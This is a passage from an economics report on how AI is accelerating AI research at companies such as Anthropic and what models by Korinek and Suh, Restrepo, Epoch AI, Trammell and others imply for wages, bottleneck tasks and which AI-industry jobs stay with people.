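Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might still disagree with METR.

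There is still some reason to trust the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR had not expected it, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two times and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

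### Ten times the labor for twice the progress

A doubling of progress is a smaller increase than eight times the code, but Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it implies researchers are getting much more than twice as much work done. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and researchers find better methods. Suppose each source contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate and total progress doubles to four, better methods must triple their contribution to three units. If methods had initially contributed twice as much as compute, their contribution would have to grow by a factor of 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from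 AI.

Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that research output grows with the square root of each, so doubling or tripling output with the same compute takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new improvement then takes more work. Some Anthropic staff informally estimate the gain at about twelve times.

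The result depends on how well labor can substitute for compute, which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates did not settle. Cotra's formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which is between those estimates. If researchers and experiments were useless without each other, more labor alone would not have sped up progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore takes METR's finding as evidence against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though he allows that compute may still limit progress later. That seems right if AI sped up progress by supplying labor, but the finding is weaker evidence if AI mainly helped researchers get more out of each experiment.

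Even if the tenfold figure is correct, it doesn't measure how the value of a human researcher has changed. Two hypothetical companies could both fit Cotra's formula, each with a fixed amount of compute and ten times as much research labor as before. In the first, AI can only work under a researcher's direction, so each person does the work of ten. In the second, AI works alone, and an hour of a person's work is worth the same as an hour of AI's. In both, the value of a given amount of research stays the same, and the calculation leaves out the cost of running the AI.

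| | AI needs a researcher to direct it | AI works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Research output | 3.2 times as high | 3.2 times as high |
| Value of an hour of a researcher's work | 3.2 times as high | Falls by 68 percent |

Progress speeds up equally at both companies, but researchers are worth more than three times as much at the first and less than a third as much at the second. Anthropic still seems closer to the first in the most important work. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

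### Is delegated work automated work?

Narayanan argued that people were reading too much into Anthropic's September chart. He distinguished handing tasks to AI from automating them, and automating tasks from automating the whole research process, and said that none of these necessarily speeds up progress.

Narayanan's argument draws on software engineering, where many people had expected a year earlier that output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster, they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited. Narayanan expects a similar result in AI research as AI leads more of it. AI will take over the work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people will keep the necessary but hard-to-define work between tasks.

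Narayanan also says that individual researchers have become more productive while science's collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Companies may not notice, because they can see productivity rise immediately but recognize real progress only in retrospect.

METR's assessment, which appeared about six weeks later, is evidence against the idea that delegation might leave the speed of progress unchanged. If METR is right about the cause, Anthropic's progress is well over one and a half times as fast as it would be without AI. In that case, the software precedent was a poor guide here, perhaps because an AI company can turn extra code and experiments into a better product more directly than most software firms can.

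METR's findings support Narayanan on the automation of the whole process. So does OpenAI's September statement, which Narayanan quotes, that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Cotra's estimate is also consistent with this view, because if a tenfold increase in labor only doubles progress, most of the gain from delegation does not reach the final result.

The paradox about science is harder to test. METR measured benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, which a company could improve without making equal progress on anything else. METR is unsure how closely these scores track real-world usefulness, and adds that models are reaching the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. This matters less for researchers' pay than for science, because employers pay for progress they can see and sell, and may keep doing so even if that progress later turns out to be narrower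 than they thought.

How long people will remain the bottleneck is a separate question. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found nothing obvious that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of METR's analysis of bottlenecks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

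### Are AI companies still hiring?

Anthropic has continued to hire as AI has taken the lead in more of its work. Cotra describes its human workforce as growing at about the same rate as before, so further acceleration would have to come from AI. METR examined headcount data during its assessment, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published how many researchers and engineers they have hired since February 2026, or at what level of experience.

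Continued hiring fits the view that AI still complements these workers, but it is also what we would expect from a fast-growing company with more work than it can handle. Anthropic reports that its employees, with AI's help, now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Banks likewise kept employing tellers while they were opening branches. If an AI company's growth slowed, the same technology could lead it to hire far fewer people.

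An AI company could also hire fewer beginners, as other employers of software developers have, without any fall in its total staff. Claude does best at tasks in which someone else has set the goal, which Anthropic describes as a beginner's work. One employee, impressed by a project that Claude had done with little help, compared Claude to a junior colleague. Another missed the small favors that people used to ask of each other, such as help with running a script, and saw each request to Claude as a lost chance to work with someone. In an earlier study of its engineers, from the time of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic raised the question of how people would learn from mentors in such a workplace.

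## What happens to wages if people are needed for no task at all?

In most economic models, once machines can do every task, workers earn at most what it costs to have a machine do the same work. That could be much less than people earn today, or much more. The models also differ on whether machines will ever take over the last few tasks and how many years of high pay would come first. Much of the difference is in what stays scarce once human labor no longer is: land, factories, compute or nothing.

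### Automation against investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can do. They break work into tasks far smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, putting it into words and reading students' faces. A task's complexity is the amount of computation a machine needs to do it. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as computing improves.

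Breaking work into small tasks this way weakens the hope that new jobs will replace old ones. A prompt engineer decides what result to aim for, writes instructions, reads the output and decides whether to try again. People did all of these tasks long before generative AI. If machines can do every small task, they can also do any new job that combines those tasks.

The small tasks complement each other, so workers gain at first when machines take over some of them. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to one of their examples, an economy with ten units of capital (machines of every kind) for each unit of labor and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between tasks. Output and the wage both start at 1.

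| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Wages rise until machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, because people can concentrate on the rest. After that, wages fall because too little human-only work is left to keep labor scarce. At 91 percent, workers start to do some of the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labor earns only as much as a unit of capital. By then the wage has fallen 85 percent from its peak, although 9 percent of tasks still require a person.

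The 91 percent threshold depends only on the amount of capital per worker. With 100 units per worker instead of ten, it would be 99 percent. Wages therefore depend on whether automation, which makes labor less scarce, outpaces investment, which makes labor scarcer again.

If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year. Wage growth rises with faster automation until it peaks at 18 percent a year, when that share shrinks by 9 percent a year. If the share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, investment cannot keep up and the wage drops to the return on capital. These limits are probably too high, because the same values let a highly automated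 economy invest enough to grow by 18 percent a year.

If there is an upper limit to how complex tasks can be, wages collapse however much people save. Such a limit may well exist, since the human brain has finite computing capacity. In a simulation where machines can do every task after 20 years, wages collapse some time after year 14. When full automation takes five years, they collapse after about three. In a mixed scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but never reach the most complex ones. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but they start growing again around year nine, when investment has caught up.

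Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, accounts for 10 percent of output, wages peak after about ten years even when complexity has no limit, because adding capital becomes less and less worthwhile. If AI also automates research, productivity can rise fast enough to lift wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh consider both effects likely but do not model them together, so they leave open which would be stronger.

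The size of the collapse is also uncertain. Trammell calls the calculation of the final wage misguided. It starts from a formula that fits today's economy and changes one number until capital fully replaces labor, while holding another constant. Holding a different number constant would fit today's economy equally well and could give almost any final wage. The model is therefore more useful for showing when wages would fall than how far.

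### Paid by the compute they save

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that machines can do any kind of work with enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. It separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics are supplementary, because people would miss them but the economy could grow without more of them.

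Machines eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task. If only people did one of these tasks, its output would stay fixed while the output of everything else kept growing, and it would soon be worthwhile to use some compute on it.

The wage follows from what a worker saves. Suppose a machine needs 20 units of compute to do a person's work. Once machines are doing some of every bottleneck task, an employer who hires that person frees 20 units for other uses, so the person is worth as much as 20 units of compute. If a unit earns $2 an hour, competition pushes the wage to $40. In general:

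Wage = value of a unit of compute × units needed to replace the worker

Output = value of a unit of compute × (total compute + units needed to replace all workers)

People who can do several tasks choose the one that would take the most compute. Restrepo assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, so the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant level. As compute grows, the economy does more of every bottleneck task in the same proportions, and each unit stays as useful as before. The next table applies the formulas to 100 such workers, using invented numbers.

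| | 8,000 units of compute | 80,000 units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $40 | $40 |
| Hourly output | $20,000 | $164,000 |
| Labor share | 20% | 2.4% |

Output grows about eightfold and the wage stays the same, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of compute. If better software halves the compute needed for every task, a unit of compute becomes worth twice as much and the wage is still $40. The wage falls only if software improves more at the worker's own task than at others. In a large economy, halving the compute needed for that task alone would lower the wage to about $20.

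To show how far labor's share could fall, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹, and that they might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. At the lower estimate, 8 billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second, about 80,000 times as many as today's computers. If replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, labor's share can stay above half until computing capacity has doubled about 16 times, or 23 times at the higher estimate. A hundredfold increase after that would cut the share to about 1 percent. Nobody knows whether copying a worker's output takes that much computation, so these numbers could be far off in either direction.

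Supplementary work offers steady jobs, but pay cannot exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers. If it did, employers would switch to machines.

Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than before AGI, as long as labor and compute are the only scarce inputs. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced goods in the old way, they would earn the old wages. If the AGI economy paid them less than that, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so it must pay them at least as much as they would earn in the zone.

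This argument fails if people also need land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. It also applies only to total wages, so a group with unusually high pay, such as AI researchers, could lose a great deal while others gained.

How suddenly wages would fall depends on whether compute or software limits automation. If compute is the limit, employers automate a worker's last task only once the wage has risen to the cost of the compute, so pay doesn't drop suddenly. If software is the limit and compute is plentiful, pay can be far above that cost when a new system becomes able to do the task, and it then drops at once. Losing the last task is therefore most dangerous for people whose work employers have long wanted to automate and already have the chips to automate.

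In the version of Restrepo's model where AI also does science, technology improves as compute grows. His formulas then imply that wages in production rise with technology, though more slowly than output.

Results about the distant future may have little bearing on the lifetime of anyone now working. The hosts of the economics podcast Empiricrafting expect labor's share to stay above zero for centuries, because some work will face social or physical limits. One of them gave about a 70 percent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

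### The last 1 percent of tasks

Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) gives dates for this process. It simulates how investment in chips and software leads to automation, which raises output and pays for more investment. It measures AI in "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person. Digital workers and people can both do automated tasks, but only people can do the others. Every task is necessary, and the tasks complement each other.

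80,000 Hours describes a model run in which AI can do 10 percent of tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Wages rise about tenfold until around 2037, then crash to almost nothing. They probably keep rising for some years after AI can do every task because the economy still has to build enough compute to replace everyone. In a second run, people remain necessary for 1 percent of tasks and wages never crash.

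A simplified example shows why such a small change can matter so much. Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of 100 tasks, and 100 people do one each. If machines do 99 of the tasks for almost nothing, all 100 people can do the last one. Output rises a hundredfold, and so does pay, because human labor is the only scarce input. If machines can do the last task too, nobody will pay a person more than the price of a digital worker, however large output has become. This extends the two-task example from the start of this report to a whole economy, except that here everyone can move to the remaining task.

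80,000 Hours writes that wages in the second run increase indefinitely, though its later chart shows them leveling off at a high level. *GATE*'s formulas imply that they level off, because the model holds all technology other than AI constant and people can do only so much of the last 1 percent. Wages fall so low in the first run because each new digital worker leaves the others with less equipment and land or natural resources. In the formulas, output depends on both, but factories and other equipment take time to build, and land or natural resources never increase.

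The model's specific numbers deserve little weight. Epoch AI says they are not its forecasts and recommends the model mainly for studying broad patterns. Under the default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build the model, consider this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Its recommended AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, and it does not explicitly include the robots that physical work would require.

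The difference between 99 and 100 percent is better founded because it doesn't depend on these dates or growth rates, but it does require the last 1 percent to be a bottleneck. If the remaining human tasks were supplementary in Restrepo's sense, such as live entertainment, the economy could grow without more of them, and their value need not rise with output. Korinek and Suh are more hopeful about work that society reserves for people, such as the work of priests and judges. Their model treats every task as a necessary complement to the rest, so enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep labor scarce and wages growing.

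### From the office to physical work

Machines may take over cognitive work long before they can do physical work. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) therefore divides the economy into an intelligence sector, made up of everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although they take a lot of thought. In this model, AI can replace people only in the intelligence sector, and workers can move freely between the two.

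The intelligence and physical sectors complement each other. Better teaching materials, for example, are of limited use without a teacher and a classroom. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, it raises output and makes physical work more valuable, so pay rises at first. But it also pushes people out of the intelligence sector and into physical work, where the amount of equipment hasn't changed. Each additional worker then adds less than the last, as when more builders share the same few cranes. Eventually this crowding outweighs the gain from higher output, and pay falls for everyone because people can move between sectors.

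In the baseline simulation, wages start to fall when AI does about 37 percent of intelligence tasks, according to Business Insider's *AI pay gains could peak soon, but a Penn professor sees a way out*. This is a share of intelligence tasks only, so it isn't directly comparable with the 82 percent in Korinek and Suh's example, which is a share of all tasks. The baseline also holds the amount of AI constant.

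If AI capital, the stock of machines that do intelligence work, doubles every six months, wages instead rise throughout the period of automation and level off after AI has replaced everyone in the intelligence sector. A larger stock of AI does more work on the tasks it can already do, which makes physical work more valuable. Extending AI to new tasks displaces people. "Faster AI progress" can mean either change, and in this model they affect pay differently.

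Kording and Marinescu call this leveling off intelligence saturation. However much AI there is, it can only help people make the best use of a limited amount of physical work. If remote services could easily replace physical goods and services, automation would hurt wages more while it was under way, but wages could grow without limit afterwards.

In their model, automation can lower wages only if it reduces the share of workers in the intelligence sector, so tracking that share could help show whether this danger is close. If the share is steady or rising, workers are not yet crowding into physical jobs. A falling share does not guarantee lower wages, however, because output may still grow fast enough to make up for the crowding.

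### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling too low to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The argument is only about wages, so people might still live well on dividends or public benefits.

AGI would act like an enormous increase in the number of workers. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge project. If AGI workers multiply faster than the railroads, factories and other equipment they use, each worker, human or not, adds less to output.

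AGI might also speed up construction and invention, and Barnett thinks this could keep wages stable or rising for many years. He does not expect this to last forever, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy will still be scarce, and adding workers will leave less of both for each worker.

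Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth held wages near subsistence for the same reason. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because people starved and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AGI would remove this floor if it could do the same work on less energy than a person needs.

Trammell agrees that this could happen but not that full automation makes it inevitable. He argues that wages could stay decent even if a robot can do a person's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity, contrary to a common worry. If that kilowatt-hour produces something valuable, the owner of the power plant can charge a lot for it, and a person who does the same work can earn just as much. Cheap robots in one industry lower pay in that industry, but robots in every industry lower pay generally only if they crowd some other resource that production needs.

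He considers several formulas for an economy in which machines can produce everything without people. The table gives the wage under three of them as machine capacity grows, starting from 100 in each case. The figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| | No machines | Machine capacity of 100 | Machine capacity of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still complement machines somewhat | 100 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
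| Machines replace people perfectly, nothing else is scarce | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines replace people perfectly, natural resources are very scarce | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Only the bottom row resembles Barnett's prediction. In the top row, labor's share of output falls to 9 percent and then to 1 percent while pay rises a hundredfold. In the middle row, adding machines doesn't change the wage, but the switch to full automation could already have raised or lowered it from today's level.

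The likelihood of that prediction depends partly on how much natural resources matter. Suppose they account for 10 percent of output, and the numbers of AGI workers and machines both grow a thousandfold. The wage then halves, and doubling productivity would cancel the loss. Trammell considers natural resources' drag on wages weak because they currently receive a relatively small share of income, at least while the economy is not too different from today's. Barnett's long-run scenario assumes a very different economy, so their views are closer than they seem. Commenting on Trammell's post, Barnett wrote that they had named almost exactly the same conditions.

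Their timescales differ, though. Physical limits to technology cannot explain a wage crash within 20 years. For wages to crash that soon, factories and equipment would have to lag far behind AGI, and AGI would have to speed up both construction and invention too little to prevent the crash. This is possible, but the case for it is less obvious than the long-run argument.

Trammell also argues that wages could fall even if land isn't scarce. Owners can put their capital into tools that help people or into production that needs no people. If only production without people becomes more productive, owners will move capital out of offices, vehicles and workshops and into robot factories, leaving workers with less to work with. In a simple version of his formula, doubling the productivity of robot-only production halves the wage. Wages can still rise if the tools that help people improve almost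 as quickly, so the outcome depends on which inventions companies pursue. Trammell's argument is a strong objection to the view that more capital always helps workers.

### Comparative advantage while compute is scarce

Even if AI does every job better than people, people may still get some jobs because the AI's computing power is worth more in other work. In Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives the example of an AI that can use some computing power to produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the AI for engineering and the person for medicine produces $2,200. Using the AI as a doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the person gets the job despite being only a fifth as productive at it.

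A person has what economists call a comparative advantage in a job when they give up less by doing it than the AI would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, so Smith thinks people could keep plentiful, well-paid work as long as limits on compute force AI's owners to choose between uses.

Barnett replies that comparative advantage explains why people would have work, but not how well it would pay. Someone can always find work by accepting a low enough wage. In the doctor example, as compute grows, more AI engineers push down the value of engineering. Once an hour of engineering is worth less than $1,000, some AI moves into medicine. The human doctor's hourly wage is then a fifth of the hourly value of the AI's computing power. If that value falls to $100, the doctor earns $20.

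Restrepo makes the same point in terms of trade between countries. A small country can specialize in one good, but a country with vast resources produces both and sets their prices. AI would be the large country, so people couldn't keep any bottleneck task to themselves.

Smith argues that compute won't become too cheap to matter. As AI gets more abundant, society gets richer and spends more on what AI produces, so the value of using AI elsewhere keeps rising without limit. Restrepo's model supports only part of this argument. If compute is the constraint, its value falls as it becomes more abundant but never reaches zero, and it rises in the long run only if technology keeps improving. Comparative advantage guarantees that human work keeps some value, but it isn't enough to guarantee rising pay.

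Smith's own main worry is that AI could do to people what cars did to horses. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but they needed stables on expensive city land and people to look after them, and owners found better uses for both. People don't need compute, but they do need energy, and AI might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford food. Smith thinks most governments would step in before that happened. He also notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which suggests that chips will stay scarce for reasons other than energy.

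### How long would high wages last?

The models give very different answers, and some give no dates at all.

| Model and assumption | When high wages end |
|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, machines can do every task in 20 years | After year 14 |
| Korinek and Suh, machines can do every task in five years | After about three years |
| Korinek and Suh, no limit to complexity, slow automation | Never |
| The same, with a resource in fixed supply | Wages peak after about ten years and lose their advantage over capital after 25 |
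| *GATE*, AI can do every task by the early 2030s | Around 2037 |
| *GATE*, people necessary for 1 percent of tasks | Never |
| Kording and Marinescu, baseline | When AI does about 37 percent of intelligence tasks |
| Restrepo | No date; when AI can do a worker's last task and enough compute is available |

If machines can eventually do everything, faster progress in their abilities shortens the period of high pay before then. The loss is proportionally larger for people who still have to train. Suppose a skill takes four years to learn and high pay lasts 14 years from now. A student who starts today can expect ten years of high pay. If high pay lasts seven years, the student gets three, so halving the period cuts the student's benefit by 70 percent. If it lasts three years, it ends before the student graduates, while someone who already has the skill gets all three.

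For this reason, 80,000 Hours recommends skills that are quick to learn relative to their value, and considers eight years of medical school much riskier than it used to be. Medicine might still be a good choice if people keep doing physical work for decades, but students have to decide long before they know whether that will happen.

The models mostly leave out retraining. By default, *GATE* assumes that everyone can move immediately to the remaining tasks, so the whole population can share the high pay for the last 1 percent of tasks. With another setting, nobody can change tasks. People whose task AI has taken over then miss out on the higher pay, while workers who do the remaining tasks become even scarcer. Reality is probably somewhere in between. In Anthropic's 2026 scenario model, a software engineer, for example, may find it difficult to become an electrician, which can cause a lasting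 rise in unemployment.

Retraining is harder still if the direction of change reverses. In Korinek and Suh's mixed scenario, wages collapse within a few years and recover around year nine. Smith imagines a similar reversal in medicine, where AI takes over doctors' work but the compute becomes more valuable for other uses a decade later, after the medical schools have closed.

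## Which parts of AI work might stay with people?

People are hardest to replace today in deciding what to build, judging the results and fitting AI into customers' businesses. They are protected mostly by weaknesses in current AI that its developers are trying to fix. Physical delays, laws and customers' preferences may protect people for longer, but they apply to less of AI work.

### The slowest step sets the pace

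American farms sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones uses these prices to show where the money goes after automation. Combine harvesters made corn very cheap, so most of the $4 pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, where much of the work still needs people.

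Economists also call such bottlenecks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that every task is necessary, so total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest one. They consider a future in which machines can do unlimited amounts of 95 percent of tasks but none of the other 5 percent. If people do no more of the remaining work than before, output rises to only about 3.6 times its earlier level, by their formula and at their preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3. Some tasks seem likely to stay with people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or negotiating a delicate business deal, which are both examples from the paper.

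Amdahl's law sets a similar limit for a single job. Suppose a software project takes an engineer 40 hours, and AI learns to do all but four hours of the work in almost no time. The engineer can now finish ten projects in the time one used to take, and improving AI's part of the work further can't raise that number.

But those four hours are now the most profitable part of the job to automate. Before AI, a tool that halved them would have shortened the project from 40 hours to 38 and raised output by about 5 percent. Now the same tool would double output. So a weak link raises both the pay of the people who work on it and the reward for replacing them.

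Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), observes that many economists and people who expect AI to transform the economy soon disagree mainly about how long weak links last. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Charles Jones allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so anyone who thinks full automation is possible should expect the constraint to disappear.

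In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines take over the last weak links. This happens before 2060 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. If they improve at the slower rate of American business as a whole, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not some tasks stay with people forever. Workers then couldn't tell from national growth figures that the last tasks were about to be automated.

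### When tasks multiply each other's quality

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when those people end up with a better job and when employers need fewer of them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives part of the answer by extending the O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the product. In this version, the qualities of a job's tasks are multiplied together, and a worker who hands one task to a machine can spend more time on the rest. For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can think harder about strategy.

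In a simplified example with invented numbers, a worker divides 40 hours equally between four tasks, and doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. A machine does each task 80 percent as well as the worker does in ten hours.

| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.0 |
| One | 13.3 | 1.9 |
| Two | 20 | 2.6 |
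| Three | 40 | 2.0 |
| All four | None | 0.4 |

Handing two of the four tasks to the machine more than doubles the value of the result, even though the machine is worse than the worker at every task. Handing it all four destroys most of that value. Automating the last task improves the result only if the machine does it better than a person who spends the full 40 hours on it. This helps to explain why a person can stay useful long after AI has matched how well they used to do each part of the job. But automating everything also saves the employer a salary, so in practice a somewhat worse machine may be good enough.

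Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure scores, which add up how much of each task AI can do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. But the benefit of more attention must have a limit, since few documents get twice as good when their author spends 40 hours on them instead of 20. Gans also warns that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat, because the worker contributes more but the employer has a better alternative.

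### Deciding what to build and answering for it

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software engineering as a sandwich, in which engineers decide what to build, design and write the software, and deliver a result that they have tested and will answer for. AI has compressed the middle layer, but that layer was always a smaller part of the job than outsiders imagined. Earlier studies found that developers spend anywhere from 9 to 61 percent of their time coding.

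*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

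| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Versions released | 1.3 |

(Narayanan and Kapoor cite the study as finding eight times the code and 30 percent more releases. The eightfold figure is for agents that work alongside the developer, which went with only 20 percent more releases.)

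Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which makes the two strong complements. They also find that since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared in most of the app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps hasn't risen. The study covers mostly public projects, so it could miss gains in software that companies write for themselves. It also can't show whether each release got better. Still, it is the most direct evidence that human steps limit what AI coding achieves.

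It is less clear whether they will keep doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI won't remove the outer layers. In their view, once AI can make a decision, every competitor can make it equally well, so companies look for an advantage in harder decisions and people move up to those. This is a good reason to expect that there will always be something left to decide, but not that people will decide it better than AI or that it will take as many of them.

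Their case for the delivery layer depends partly on AI's current failings. Because today's AI is so unreliable, they call it reckless to ship important software that nobody has fully tested and understood. They cite a study of volunteers' coding sessions in which only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into the developers' saved work. Code accepted with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the human rate. But AI companies work to reduce failures like these. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to loosen if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later stages, and Anthropic already uses Claude for part of its code review.

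Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting. A crane also replaces many people who used to lift by hand, so the comparison fits a future with fewer engineers on each project. Total employment would then depend on how much more software people want. Narayanan and Kapoor think people want far more, since modern cars already run on about 100 million lines of code.

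### Choosing what to research

Jones makes a similar argument about research, noting that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. If they choose badly, faster experiments only produce useless results sooner, so choosing problems and judging results could be the weak links that limit AI research.

The opposing view is that AI will learn judgment like any other skill. Much of what researchers call judgment or taste is predicting which experiment will be informative, which surprising result is a bug, and which method will still work on a larger model. People get better at this by making predictions and checking the results. An AI system could do the same with a company's records of past experiments or with thousands of small new ones. In Anthropic's comparison of next steps, Claude got better within five months at improving on researchers' poor choices, though its choices were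 still usually worse than their good ones.

*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) gives a reason some judgment might stay human permanently. AI learns from records, and some of what people know comes from living through situations that leave no adequate record, as when a teacher senses that a student has stopped listening. The paper cites an experiment in which consultants had to draw on both an interview with an executive and a company's internal data. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

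GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that experiment is weak evidence about current models. Even if Wong is right about teachers, the argument applies poorly to AI researchers, who, like programmers, leave unusually full records of their work. More and more of their discussions also take place in writing or with an AI model. The main exception may be the largest decisions, such as which big training run to start, because AI has few examples of them to learn from.

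A company also has to choose its goals, such as whether to develop a cheaper model or a safer one. That choice depends on what the owners and managers want, and they may keep it for themselves even if AI could predict the consequences better. This work is secure, but a company needs only a few people to do it.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive even if some steps in research remain bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd said that Jack Clark of Anthropic had estimated a 60 percent chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028.

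### Engineers who work with customers

A forward-deployed engineer works inside a customer's business to get software running there. The data company Palantir invented the role and, until 2016, employed more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). AI companies have copied the role because many customers buy a model and then can't connect it to their own data, systems and ways of working. On a typical day, the engineer might write code, clean up data and explain the plan to the customer's executives.

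Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, reports that postings for these jobs between January and August 2026 were up more than 1,000 percent on a year earlier, while postings for all technology jobs rose by 13 percent. The median advertised salary was about $188,000, 30 percent more than for ordinary software engineers, and some of these jobs at Anthropic pay up to $400,000.

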